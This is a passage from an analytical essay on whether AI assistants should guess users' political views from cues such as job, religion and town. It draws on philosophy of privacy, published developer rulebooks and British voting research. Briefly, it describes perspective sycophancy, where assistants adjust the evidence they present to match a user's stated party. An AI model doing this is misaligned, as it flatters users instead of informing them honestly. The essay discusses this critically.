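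Rumbold and Wilson therefore consider it acceptable to detect flu from tweets, but not suicidal thoughts. They mention that statistical models can predict voting patterns, but don't say whether this is acceptable. The answer probably varies from person to person, because some people put a party's poster in the window and others won't tell their husbands how they vote. The driver's question about the minimum wage doesn't show which sort of person she is. Rumbold and Wilson also say that a reasonable observer should consider the norms of minorities, so an assistant could not simply assume that she is as open as the average user.

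The most direct reply comes from Mainz (2022), whose *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends the Inference Principle, which holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's political example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim all about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that truck are very likely to vote Republican, as Jones does. Jones wanted to keep his vote private, but he chose to talk about the truck, and Tim obtained the other data legitimately. Mainz asks how a series of legitimate steps could end in a violation.

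Mainz adds that the contrary view demands too much. On that view, if Tim knew about the correlation beforehand and knew that he couldn't stop himself from drawing the conclusion, he would have some obligation to look away from the truck and cover his ears when Jones began to talk. A developer could avoid this problem, though, by training an assistant not to draw certain conclusions, or at least not to store them in its memory profile.

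The Inference Principle also offers developers limited protection. It covers Tim's inference, but not everything he might do with the result. Mainz concedes that it may not apply when someone asks for facts knowing that they will reveal more than the other person realises, since that can amount to deception. An assistant would be in this position if it asked the driver about her parish to estimate her vote, but not if it used a parish she had mentioned unprompted.

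Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, worry about inferences that people cannot foresee or check. They propose that whoever holds the data should have to justify certain high-risk inferences in advance, including those that damage privacy or reputation. On the Oxford Internet Institute's website, they call for standards on when it is acceptable to infer political opinions from unintuitive sources, such as clicking behaviour. Mainz's reply does not refute the moral claim behind this legal proposal, because requiring a good reason for a sensitive inference does not assume that every such inference violates a right.

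The concern about inferences that users cannot foresee conflicts with the objection to stereotyping. A driver who mentions her union can foresee that this will suggest a Labour vote, because the link is a familiar stereotype. She cannot foresee what her punctuation might reveal, but few people hold stereotypes about punctuation. A developer who moved from obvious cues to obscure ones might therefore make the assistant's guesses less stereotyped but more invasive.

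On Rumbold and Wilson's account, an assistant may infringe a user's privacy just by trying to infer her politics. If it tells her a correct guess, she learns nothing new, but a colleague looking at her screen or a relative who shares her account could learn her politics. If it adjusts its answer without saying so, it hides the guess from her as well as from onlookers.

### A 60% credence and a flat belief

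An assistant with a credence (degree of confidence) of 60% that the driver votes Labour still allows that she may not. If it flatly believes that she does, it has stopped considering the alternatives. Thomson's argument applies only to flat belief. The demand to treat people as individuals also applies only to flat belief, provided the assistant gives proper weight to anything the driver says about herself.

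Defenders of doxastic wronging disagree about whether credences, like beliefs, can wrong people. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that they cannot, partly because updating a credence does not close inquiry, as forming a belief does. Moss thinks that even a belief about what is probable can be wrong if it rests only on statistics, because it may ignore the possibility that this person differs from others in her group. Gardiner notes that some of Basu and Schroeder's reasons also apply to probabilities. For example, the recovering alcoholic would take little comfort in learning that the spouse thought a relapse was only probable.

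Privacy is the most likely reason to object to an assistant being 60% confident about a user's politics. In Mainz's example, Tim learns from a model only that Jones is very likely to vote Republican, and Jones still minds. If Holmes infringes Annabel's right to privacy by trying to deduce her illness, he does so whether he ends up certain or only fairly confident.

An assistant can also come to treat a guess as if it were a fact. If it were 60% confident that a user supported Labour and saved "Labour supporter" to her memory profile, it would see no sign of that doubt in the next conversation. Giving her an answer written for Labour voters would have a similar effect, because the answer wouldn't reflect the 40% chance that she isn't one.

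### A system that may have no beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Basu and Schroeder describe a homeowner whose house was the only one on the street destroyed by a tornado. The homeowner may feel wronged, but the tornado wrongs nobody because it has no control over its path. Sceptics say that we have no more control over our beliefs, so our beliefs can't wrong anyone either. Basu and Schroeder argue that we have more control than that. The comparison with a tornado is harder to reject for a language model, because its guess follows from its training and the text it is given.

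Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, connect doxastic wronging with our expectations about how other people will think about us. The driver may have no such expectations of a program. Unlike a tornado, the developer has control, but it probably has no belief about her, since nobody at the company needs to know she exists. If the model has no beliefs either, then neither of them holds a belief that could wrong her.

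Whether the privacy argument applies to a system without beliefs depends on what counts as a privacy violation. *Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider, 2024) treats violations as states, such as belief or knowledge, that rest on illicit reasons, and a system without beliefs could not be in such a state. Munch proposes instead that privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry. He points out that the US National Security Agency's PRISM programme could plausibly violate people's privacy by collecting their data, even though the agency mostly didn't examine it. Similarly, a developer that built an assistant to profile its users' politics could be conducting such an inquiry even if no person or machine believed anything about them. Mainz draws the opposite conclusion from the absence of a mind. In Mainz's example, Tim's computer makes the inference about Jones, so there is no inference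 in Tim's mind for Jones to object to.

If the assistant tells the driver what her own views are, or hides an argument from her, she can object to that conduct without first deciding whether the assistant has a mind.

### Whether it matters that politics is chosen

People choose their politics in a way that they do not choose their race or sex. This weakens the argument from moral encroachment, which depends heavily on injustice towards disadvantaged groups, and Labour voters are not such a group. But the cues to a user's politics are often race, sex or religion, and an assistant that infers a vote from a user's ethnicity is still judging the user by ethnicity.

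If the objection to guessing rests on autonomy, guessing the driver's vote is more serious than guessing her age, because she didn't choose her age but may have spent years deciding how to vote. Her politics may be only partly chosen, since she may have inherited her party along with her religion. But she can leave the party at the next election while her age group, old job, town and church stay the same, and an assistant that relied on those cues would keep making the same guess.

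## The case for relying only on what the user says

If the retired driver has switched parties, she can tell an assistant, but this will help only if the assistant gives her word more weight than her old job, her town and her church. On the middle view, the assistant may use only the political opinions she has stated and facts that bear on her question, such as the country whose law applies. It may not infer how she votes from who she is. If she has said nothing about politics, it should give her the answer it would give anyone.

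That can't mean the same words, because a model's wording varies even when one person asks the same thing twice. It means that the arguments, the evidence and the weight of each should not depend on her identity. Let *A* be the content of the answer, *Q* her question, *S* the political views she has stated, *R* the facts relevant to the question and *D* all the other demographic cues. With the vertical bar read as "given", the rule is:

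P(*A* | *Q*, *S*, *R*, *D*) = P(*A* | *Q*, *S*, *R*)

A user's dialect and parish should not make the assistant more or less likely to give any particular answer once it has taken account of her question, her stated views and the relevant facts. This rule restricts only the assistant's answers, so a model might still form a guess about her politics in its activations.

This view avoids much of the trouble with guessing. A political remark that the driver makes herself is individualised evidence of the kind Thomson wanted, and she discloses it intentionally, so Rumbold and Wilson's objection about privacy doesn't apply. The drawback is that the assistant can't act on a correct and useful guess until she mentions her politics, but she can do that in a sentence, and she has no way to undo a guess she doesn't know about.

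### What developers' rules say

Several developers now publish rules for how their models should behave. Microsoft released its own in September 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). When OpenAI introduced its rulebook, the Model Spec, in 2024, the default behaviours included an objective point of view and asking clarifying questions when necessary (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024).

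The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), in its 27 October 2025 version, sorts instructions into five levels of authority, the lowest two being user level and guideline level. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, but much weaker signals, including context and the user's history, can override a guideline. For example, asking the model to speak like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own products, including ChatGPT, will never override a principle above guideline level.

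The strength of that promise depends on the level assigned to objectivity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness and objectivity at user level, and tone and style at guideline level. OpenAI says user-level defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". So ChatGPT is not allowed to give the driver a less objective answer because it takes her for a Labour voter. If she wants the Labour case for a higher minimum wage, she has to ask for it.

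None of these rules mentions inferred politics, so it is unclear whether putting the gains to low-paid workers first would count as a loss of objectivity, which needs an explicit instruction, or as a matter of style, which her history can change without her knowledge. OpenAI also commits to safeguarding users' privacy and preventing targeted manipulation, but both commitments are too general to settle whether silently guessing someone's vote would breach them. The promise about personalisation covers only OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages other developers who build on its models to keep to it but does not require them to, and they can explicitly override the objectivity default. A campaign group could therefore openly use its app to argue for a higher minimum wage.

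The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the high-level commitments unchanged, which would include the one on personalisation. Users must still override user-level principles explicitly. The most relevant addition is a section on memories, past chats and other context, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Inferred preferences may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

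Separating what she said from what the model concluded is close to the middle view. But the new section still permits inference as long as explicit instructions take priority, and the driver has given no instruction about the order of the arguments. The examples Cornelißen reports concern a pregnancy and a change of bank details, so readers have to extrapolate to work out how GPT should treat a guess about someone's vote. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases.

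There is also some tension over disclosure. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should work remembered information into its answers silently or naturally where it can. Cornelißen reports, as a safeguard, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation, and that GPT should explain its use of context fully and accurately to anyone who asks. That works well for a remembered nut allergy, but the driver wouldn't think to ask unless she already suspected that her church had affected GPT's answer about wages.

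All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models can do reliably.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, a document about Claude's values and character. It describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and says that Claude's behaviour might not always match that vision. Anthropic aims to be even-handed on politics, which according to Fortune (2025) means treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth".

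Treating viewpoints even-handedly is different from treating users consistently. An assistant could cover both sides of the minimum wage debate in equal depth for everyone and still put the unions' case first for the driver and the employers' case first for a shopkeeper. It could also give both of them the same one-sided answer. The middle view requires consistency, but the shared answer must also be even-handed to be any good. Anthropic's memory filter is more directly relevant to inferred politics, but it does not apply to the current chat.

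### Three replies to the driver

Suppose the assistant guesses that the driver votes Labour. It might reply, "Yes, there's a strong case for it. A higher minimum wage would mean fairer pay for people who keep the country running, as you did for thirty years. Some employers object to the cost, but they often do." Given the same facts, it might instead have put more weight on her church, guessed that she leaned right, and opened with a family-run café that can't afford a bigger wage bill.

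Mowshowitz quotes a warning from the new Spec about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The assistant does this when it trims the employers' case because it predicts the user won't care about it.

Without guessing her politics, the assistant could write: "A higher minimum wage would raise the pay of Britain's lowest-paid workers, and probably of some people who earn slightly more. Employers would have to cover the increase through lower profits, higher prices, shorter hours or fewer jobs. A small, gradual rise is less risky than a large, sudden one. Whether it's a good idea depends on the size of the rise and how much risk to jobs you would accept for better pay." This reply uses her country but not her class or religion, though it could still use an example from a bus depot.

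Or the assistant could ask whether she wants to know how a rise would affect her or whether it would be good for the country. Her question could mean either. She has retired, so a rise would affect her mainly through prices, such as the cost of home care, or through the wages of younger relatives. She can answer without revealing how she votes. Asking "Do you usually vote Labour?" would be much worse, because she would have to disclose her politics to get an answer about economics.

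The reply that makes no guess is the best of the three for this question. The assistant can add its own question at the end, so the user has something useful even if she doesn't answer it.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The rule for when to act on a guess extends to questions. Keep its *p* (the chance that the guess is right), *b* (the benefit if it is) and *h* (the harm if it is not), and let *c* be the cost of interrupting her. If she answers truthfully, the assistant can adapt correctly whatever she says, so asking gains *b* − *c*. Acting on the guess gains *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*. Asking is therefore better than giving the standard answer when

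*c* < *b*

and better than acting on the guess when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *h*).

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user means the British minimum wage, and a wrong assumption would do as much harm as a correct one would do good. Asking her is then worthwhile only if the inconvenience to her is less than a tenth of the benefit of a correct assumption. It makes more sense to write "assuming you mean the minimum wage in Britain" and let her object.

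When a guess about how a user votes is too uncertain to act on, the assistant should ask only if knowing would help the user more than the question would bother them. It probably wouldn't, since the assistant's standard answer already includes the arguments on both sides and many people dislike telling strangers how they vote.

If a user asks for help with a letter to her member of parliament about the minimum wage, the assistant should ask whether she wants to argue for a rise or against it, even if it is fairly sure of her politics. She can answer in one word, whereas a letter that argues for the wrong side is useless to her, or worse if she sends it without reading it closely. The question is about the letter, and she would expect it from anyone she asked to write one.

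OpenAI's current rules are roughly similar. Cornelißen reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, GPT should disclose its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should cover all the possibilities in an ambiguous request if it can. Asking about a user's politics can be as sensitive as guessing them, so covering both sides will often be better. If the assistant does have to ask, it can usually ask about the task rather than about the person.

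### Which facts are relevant

A sceptic could object that "facts that bear on the question" is vague enough to allow every demographic cue. A user's class and town, for example, both bear on the minimum wage in some sense.

One way to tighten the phrase is to count a fact as relevant if it would change the answer in the same way even if she held the opposite politics. Her country is relevant because British wage law applies to Labour and Conservative voters alike. Age can be relevant too, because Britain sets lower minimum rates for its youngest workers, so an 18-year-old who asked about the rate would need a different figure. The assistant can use her town to explain that a national minimum affects more employers where wages are low. Opening with exploitation because people in former mining towns supposedly distrust employers would fail the test, since it depends on predicting what she thinks.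 Her religion would matter if she asked what her church teaches about fair wages, but it has no bearing on the question she asked.

The test also has to cover the choice of facts, since an assistant could pick only the true local facts that favour one side. A developer could check whether it mentions the same facts to a café owner in the same town. Some hard cases will remain, but most are disagreements about what a good answer contains, which developers face whether or not the assistant knows anything about the user.

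Country needs particular care because it is the most useful cue but is easy to read too much into. In the spelling experiment by Jin and colleagues, adapting to a British user sometimes meant giving the opinion that British survey respondents held. OpenAI applies the same limit to localisation as to personalisation, except where legal compliance requires otherwise. Under that rule, a British user should get British wage law but not a less objective answer adjusted to match British opinion.

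### A shared answer can have a slant

Giving everyone the same answer does not make the answer neutral. Fortune reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* is more critical. It notes that the answers Anthropic rewards in training can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and concludes that the company is bringing Claude into line with current political demands in the United States. Even if Anthropic had found the exact midpoint between Republicans and Democrats, it might be far from the midpoint of opinion in South Yorkshire.

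A shared slant is in one respect worse than many individual ones, because it pushes every reader the same way. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about the minimum wage. The slants in its answers may cancel out across the group if 500 favour the unions and 500 favour the employers, but they add up if all 1,000 slightly favour the employers.

Although the tilts cancel out on average, each user still gets a tilted answer, and the cancelling makes the problem harder to find. An auditor who averaged the 1,000 answers would see no bias, even though nobody had received a balanced one. With a shared answer, a trade unionist and a café owner can ask the same question, compare answers and complain about the same paragraph, and a developer who accepts the complaint can correct the answer for all users at once. This seems a good enough reason to prefer the shared answer, as long as developers take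 complaints from outside the United States as seriously as those from Washington.

### Stated views can invite flattery

The middle view permits an assistant to use what the driver says about her politics, but the assistant could misuse this through perspective sycophancy, which means framing information so that it excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. An assistant can do this with a stated opinion at least as easily as with a guessed one. A ban on guessing would not have prevented the shift in citations that Hagar found in OpenAI and Anthropic models in October 2026, because the shift followed from a stored note of the user's party.

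So the rule needs a second part. Her stated views may help to settle what she is asking for, but they should not settle what the assistant presents as true or how much weight it gives the evidence. If she says she is a Labour member and asks how to answer a colleague who thinks a rise would cost jobs, the assistant can help her make her case and warn her where the colleague has a point. If she says she is a Labour member and asks whether a rise would cost jobs, she should get the same evidence as a Conservative. In the notation used above, *S* drops out of the second answer:

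P(*A* | *Q*, *S*, *R*) = P(*A* | *Q*, *R*)

OpenAI's rules support this, since a user who says "I'm a Labour member" is describing herself and not explicitly instructing GPT to be less objective. Constantin reports that under the October 2026 Spec, GPT should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, though it may take a side when asked. If it takes a side on the minimum wage, it should take the same side whoever asks.

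A rule this strict gives up some useful tailoring. A Labour member has probably heard the case for a higher minimum wage many times and might learn more from the case against it. But she can ask for that, and an assistant that assumed she wanted it would still be guessing what she already knows.

### Seeing and correcting what an assistant has stored

Relying on the user's word works only if the record of what she said is accurate and she can change it. Checking and correcting that record was fairly simple when ChatGPT first gained a memory. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described a list of saved notes that users could read in the settings and delete one at a time. If the driver had found "Labour supporter" on the list, she could have deleted it.

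The driver has less control when the assistant also draws on past chats. In 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT for a picture involving a pelican costume, and the newer memory feature led it to add an unrequested sign. Willison fixed the picture by telling it to "ditch the sign", but after spending years learning to control what the model sees, felt that this control was slipping away. The driver would have even less control over a guess about her politics that an assistant makes afresh from her old conversations, because there is no entry for her to delete.

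She could ask the assistant for a full account of what it has stored about her. Willison quotes a prompt that Anthropic offers to people moving their data to Claude from another assistant. It tells the other assistant to list every stored memory and anything else it has learned about the user, with dates where available and in the user's own words where possible. She could use this prompt without switching to Claude. The reply may still be incomplete, because the model may not have access to everything the surrounding software stores. Cornelißen notes that under the new Spec, GPT must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. But OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, in which memory is a separate feature. A reliable list therefore has to come from the product's settings.

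Such a list would be more useful if each entry recorded where it came from. If an entry reads only "Labour supporter", the driver can't tell whether she said it or the assistant guessed it. If it reads "Said in March that she voted Labour in 1997", she can see that it came from her, and both she and the assistant can see how little follows from it about her vote today.

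## Whether class, religion and region still predict how people vote

In 1964, about two in three British manual workers voted Labour. By about 2020, only one in four did. These figures, from Hooghe and Marks's *How does the education cleavage stack up against the classic cleavages*, include workers who did not vote. Anyone who infers from the retired driver's old job that she votes Labour is relying on a pattern from the earlier period.

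In political science, a cleavage is a lasting social division that lines up with support for particular parties. Dealignment happens when these links between social groups and parties weaken, and realignment happens when new links replace them. An assistant that guesses a user's vote from their job, church or home town relies on these links, so it matters which of them survive, and where.

### Class and the Alford index

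The simplest measure of class voting is the Alford index, which the sociologist Robert Alford devised in the 1960s:

Alford index = % of manual workers who vote left − % of everyone else who votes left

The index is 100 if every manual worker votes left and nobody else does, and 0 if class makes no difference. According to Hooghe and Marks, Labour won about 65% of manual workers and 25% of other voters in Britain in 1964, which gives an index of about 40.

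NatCen's *Britain's democracy*, a report from the British Social Attitudes survey, puts Labour's vote in the 2024 election at 30% among people in routine and semi-routine jobs and 42% among professionals and managers. The index is 30 − 42 = −12. On these figures, Labour, which trade unionists founded to represent the working class, did better among the middle class.

The index of −12 is uncertain because only 234 people in the survey had routine or semi-routine jobs. NatCen points out that in another of its surveys, from July 2024, Labour had 41% in that group and 40% among professionals and managers, which gives an index of +1. The calculation also leaves out everyone between the two ends of the class scale. Including them, with supervisors and technical workers counted as manual and the rest as non-manual, changes the index from −12 to roughly −8. All of these figures are far below the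 40 of 1964.

Class can still predict votes when the Alford index is low, because the index measures only the class gap in support for the left. In Britain, a working-class job is still a clue to how someone votes, but it now points towards Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage. In 2024 Reform won 30% of voters in routine and semi-routine jobs and 9% of professionals and managers. That 21-point gap is larger than the class gap for Labour or the Conservatives.

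Hooghe and Marks instead object that the Alford index ignores party size. They imagine a small socialist party that wins 16% of workers and 4% of everyone else. Its index is only 12, although 80% of its voters are workers. A larger party that wins 57% of workers and 38% of everyone else has an index of about 19, although most of its voters are not workers. The index therefore ranks the two in the wrong order if the aim is to find out which is more of a working-class party.

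This is less of a fault when guessing how one worker votes. The small party may be solidly working-class, but 84% of workers vote for other parties. Hooghe and Marks measure the share of a party's voters who belong to a group, but guessing one person's vote requires the share of the group who vote for the party. Several of the most striking findings about modern parties have the same limitation.

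### Fewer workers, or workers who vote differently

Elff (2007) found in *Social Structure and Electoral Behavior in Comparative Perspective* that religious voting in Western Europe had mostly held steady and that class voting had clearly fallen in only some countries. These findings challenged the view, conventional by the 2000s, that long-standing social divisions had less influence on voting than they once did. The sociologists Terry Nichols Clark and Seymour Martin Lipset had asked in 1991 whether social classes were dying.

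Part of the disagreement is over whether a cleavage declines when a group gets smaller (structural dealignment) or when its members stop voting alike (behavioural dealignment). The political scientist Robin Best, writing in 2011 on the declining electoral relevance of the old groups, stressed that a group's shrinking is more or less irreversible, whereas a group that has changed its voting habits may change them back.

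Suppose that 300 of a town's 1,000 voters go to church every week and 210 of them, or 70%, vote for a Christian party. Forty years later, only 100 go to church, and 70 of them vote for the party. The party has lost two thirds of its churchgoing vote, but a guess that a particular churchgoer supports it would still be right 70% of the time, though there are fewer churchgoers to guess about. If there were still 300 churchgoers but only 120 of them backed the party, the same guess would be right 40% of the time. Party strategists have to worry about both changes, but only the second makes an assistant's guess about a churchgoer less accurate.

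Goldberg (2019), in *The evolution of cleavage voting in four Western countries*, separated changes in how groups voted from changes in their size, using election surveys conducted between 1952 and 2015 in Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. For each election, Goldberg estimated how likely each class or religious group was to vote for each party, then combined the differences between groups into one number, giving more weight to larger groups and parties. Goldberg then repeated the calculation with the groups kept at their original sizes, so any fall that still appeared in the number had to come from changes in voting behaviour.

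Where class became a poorer guide to people's votes, the main reason was that people in the same class had stopped voting alike. In Britain, class voting fell a long way between the 1960s and 2015, and the shrinking of the working class added noticeably to the fall only in the last two elections. Swiss class voting also fell because voters' behaviour changed. In the Netherlands, class voting was already weak when the data began in the 1980s, and in the United States it went up and down without a trend.

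The figures in Hooghe and Marks allow a more direct check. Dividing workers' share of a party's voters by their share of the public gives the factor by which knowing that someone is a worker raises or lowers the probability that they vote for that party. Bayes' rule gave the same kind of factor for the imaginary Mass-goers.

| Party | Factor in the first survey | Factor around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
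| German Social Democrats | 1.58 (1957) | 1.13 |
| Norwegian Labour Party | 1.41 (1957) | 0.80 |
| British Labour Party | 1.40 (1964) | 0.91 |

Workers in Germany are still slightly more likely than average to vote for the Social Democrats, but workers in Norway and Britain are now slightly less likely than average to vote for their countries' Labour parties.

Hooghe and Marks subtract workers' share of the public from their share of a party's voters, instead of dividing one by the other. For British Labour, the difference falls from 21.5 points to −1. Much of that fall occurred because workers shrank from 53% of the British public to 11%, under a definition that the researchers call reasonably consistent, and this makes the decline look more complete than it does when measured as a ratio. Even if the ratio had stayed at its 1964 level, the difference would have dropped to about 4 points.

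Goldberg also describes a third change, in which members of a group stop voting. British professionals and unskilled workers turned out at fairly similar rates until 2001, but by 2015 professionals were about twice as likely to vote. American professionals and managers were about twice as likely to vote as labourers and farm workers in 2004. Most published figures on party choice exclude non-voters. If a party wins 30% of working-class voters and half the working class stays at home, only 15% of working-class adults voted for it. An assistant that infers which party a bus driver votes for is also assuming that the driver votes.

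### When the British class divide collapsed

*The rise and fall of class voting in Britain, 1885–2024* (2026) tracks class voting across 37 general elections by matching constituency results to census data on residents' jobs. In a summary of the research, Oliver Heath and Humphrey Southall compare Labour's vote in the most working-class constituencies with its vote in the most middle-class ones. The gap grew from 7 points in 1906 to 34 in 1922, then averaged 29 until the early 1990s. It was 31 points in 1992, 24 in 2010 and 12 in 2024, the smallest since 1910. The Conservatives' class gap held until about 2015, then fell sharply after the Brexit referendum, to 8 points by 2019.

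Heath and Southall think the timing counts against explanations based on gradual social change, such as rising affluence or fading class identity. They give more weight to what the parties did. Under Tony Blair, Labour moved to the right on the economy, loosened its ties with the unions and chose more middle-class candidates. This explanation is plausible, but timing alone can't prove it, and a shrinking working class gave Labour a good reason to look for votes elsewhere. The class gap had held steady for about seventy years, then shrank by more than half over the eight elections after 1992, so guesses based on the class politics of the 1980s would now be unreliable.

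Goldberg's surveys show a longer decline, beginning in the 1960s and levelling off between the late 1970s and the early 2000s. The difference may be partly because Goldberg studied individual voters and the newer research studied places, which can give very different results. In 2024 Labour did 12 points better in the most working-class constituencies than in the most middle-class ones, but in NatCen's main survey it did 12 points worse among people with routine jobs than among professionals.

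Both can be true, because many people in a working-class constituency are not working-class themselves. Professionals there may be unusually loyal to Labour, or these places may have other things in common, such as more renters or ethnic minority voters. So the driver's job and town could predict opposite votes, even if both are "working-class". In that case, an assistant that treated both as evidence for the same conclusion would be wrong about at least one of them.

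### Religion

Goldberg sorted people by denomination and by whether they regularly went to church. On this measure, religion had little influence on British votes in the 1960s and has had little since. Elff found that religious cleavages were mostly stable, but a stable cleavage can still be useless for guessing how someone votes. For most of the driver's life, knowing that she went to Mass every week would have added little to a guess about her party.

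Religion used to matter much more to how people voted in Switzerland and the Netherlands, but its influence there declined. In Switzerland, the decline came from changes in how religious groups voted. The Christian Democrats, traditionally a Catholic party, opened up to all Christians but attracted few Protestants and kept losing Catholics. In the Netherlands, where separate parties for Catholics, Protestants and Calvinists had merged into one, the decline also came mostly from changes in how religious groups voted, and partly from the loss of churchgoers.

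Goldberg's figures show a weak link between religion and voting in the United States, apart from a peak in 1960, when John F. Kennedy, a Catholic, ran for president. The figures probably understate how informative religion is, because they combine White evangelicals, who vote heavily Republican, and Black Protestants, who vote heavily Democratic, in a single Protestant category. The particular kind of Protestant church an American belongs to can therefore be a very good clue to their vote, although "Protestant" alone is a poor one.

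Religion may be gaining some importance in Britain through national identity. Using the 2025 British Social Attitudes survey, Curtice, Morton and Swan (2026) found in *Who supports Reform?* that among people who named a party they supported, 29% of Christians backed Reform, compared with 22% of people with no religion and 7% of people of other religions. The largest difference is between Christians and members of minority religions, so these figures are more informative about a Muslim or Hindu user than about the driver. An assistant that used them would be close to guessing from ethnicity, since only 8% of people from ethnic minorities supported Reform. The Christian group also includes many people who rarely attend a service, so the 29% may not apply to someone who goes to Mass every week.

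### Region

Politics is nationalised when the same parties compete over the same issues throughout a country, and each party gains or loses support in all regions at once. In a fully nationalised country, an assistant could learn nothing from a user's region except what sort of people tend to live there. Most Western democracies became more nationalised as mass parties and national media spread, but several regions remain exceptions.

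The Scottish National Party won 30% of the Scottish vote in 2024 and stood nowhere else, so an assistant that knows a user lives in Leeds can rule it out. Reform contested no seats in Northern Ireland that year. In *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century*, Crulli and Emanuele (2025) surveyed 10,701 people in seven Western European countries and asked which party could credibly represent people on the periphery against the centre. Across all seven, people who sided with the periphery most often chose the social democrats, but in Scotland, Catalonia, the Basque Country and Galicia they chose regional parties.

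Eastern and western Germany have mostly the same parties, but support for them differs greatly between the two regions. In the February 2025 federal election, the radical-right Alternative for Germany won about 21% of the vote nationally and 39% in Thuringia, which was part of communist East Germany. Voters who live in Thuringia are much more likely to choose the party, but about six in ten of them voted for another one.

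The divide between town and country is harder to use for predicting votes. In the survey by Crulli and Emanuele, 69% of people who sided with rural areas identified with others on that side, one of the highest figures for any conflict they studied. But when asked which party could speak for rural areas, these people most often said none could. Rural voters also leaned towards traditional and nationalist positions, which parties represent more clearly, so a village address may still be indirect evidence of how someone votes.

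The research most relevant to a former mining town concerns "left behind" places. In *The changing electoral geography of England and Wales*, Furlong tested several definitions of the phrase on every general election from 1979 to 2017. The Conservatives gained at Labour's expense in constituencies that were largely older, White and working-class. Labour remained dominant in disadvantaged areas where many people had insecure work. A former mining town could fit either description, so calling it "left behind" is not enough to establish which way its vote has moved.

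The relative political leanings of places change slowly. *Fragmented and Dealigned* (Jennings, 2024) reports that the geography of the 2024 election was largely consistent with that of 2019, even though the Conservatives lost votes almost everywhere. Past results are therefore a fairly reliable guide to which of two British towns is more Labour, but a much less reliable guide to which party will come first in either.

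### Age and education

Age and education now divide British voters more than class does. In 2024 the Conservatives won 36% of voters aged 65 and over and 8% of those aged 25 to 34, while Labour won 29% of the older group and 49% of the younger. Reform won 25% of people with qualifications below A-level, the exams British pupils usually take at 18, and 5% of graduates.

The table below uses figures from NatCen and from Curtice and colleagues to compare the three cues across all parties at once. Each number is the percentage of one group that would have to switch parties for its votes to match the other group's. A score of 0 means the two groups vote identically, and 100 means they have no party in common.

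| Groups compared | Vote in 2024 | Party supported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals and managers, and people in routine or semi-routine jobs | 22 | 17 |
| Graduates, and people with qualifications below A-level | 29 | 32 |
| Younger and older people | 33 | 27 |

The two age figures aren't quite comparable, because the first compares people aged 25 to 34 with those aged 65 and over, while the second compares people under 35 with those aged 55 and over. The 2025 column also leaves out people who supported no party. With those limits, class comes last both times.

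By 2025, the best guess at which party a British voter supported had also begun to depend on education. In 2024, Labour came first among both graduates and people with few qualifications. A year later it still led among graduates, with 35%, but Reform had the support of 40% of people with qualifications below A-level and only 9% of graduates. An assistant relying on data from the 2024 election would have missed this change.

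Some less obvious cues are about as informative as class. Among people in England, 37% of those who described themselves as English rather than British supported Reform, compared with 19% of those who chose British. Reform had the support of 28% of men and 19% of women. That gap was 13 points among people under 35 and 3 points among people over 65, so sex is a more informative cue for younger people than for older ones.

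Hooghe and Marks think that education has become a cleavage in its own right across Western Europe. They trace it to the growth of the knowledge economy, which rewards people with degrees and has left many others with less income and status. People usually finish their education by early adulthood, and it shapes their work and social circle from then on. Green and socially liberal parties draw their core support from graduates, especially women and people in social and cultural professions, while radical nationalist parties draw theirs from people without higher education, especially men in production jobs.

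In eight Western European countries, higher-educated voters were over-represented among supporters of the green and liberal parties by 12 points in 1975 and 20 in 2020. Among supporters of the nationalist parties, they went from slightly over-represented to under-represented by 20 points. Hooghe and Marks conclude that education now shapes these parties about as strongly as class shaped the labour parties after the Second World War.

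A party can draw most of its voters from one educational group even though few people in that group vote for it. In six countries in the late 2010s, 69% of the green and liberal parties' voters had a higher education, but only 22% of higher-educated people voted for those parties. People without higher education made up 72% of the nationalist parties' voters, but only 11% of people without higher education voted for them. The 22% and 11% figures count non-voters. An assistant that guessed that someone without higher education voted for a nationalist party would be wrong almost nine times in ten.

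Education is no more distinctive of Republican voters than of green voters in Europe, but it supports a much better guess about how someone votes in the United States because there are only two large parties. In 2020, White Americans without a degree made up 39% of the public and 55% of Republican voters. About 41% of them voted Republican in that year's House elections and 23% voted Democratic, while most of the rest did not vote. Among those who chose one of the two main parties, about 64% voted Republican. There have been three national elections since then, most recently the midterms of November 2026.

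The economist Amory Gethin and co-authors found a similar change across Western democracies since the 1950s. Educated voters moved towards the left, but people with high incomes mostly stayed on the right. A well-paid job that requires a degree therefore gives conflicting cues about how someone votes.

### Several divisions at once

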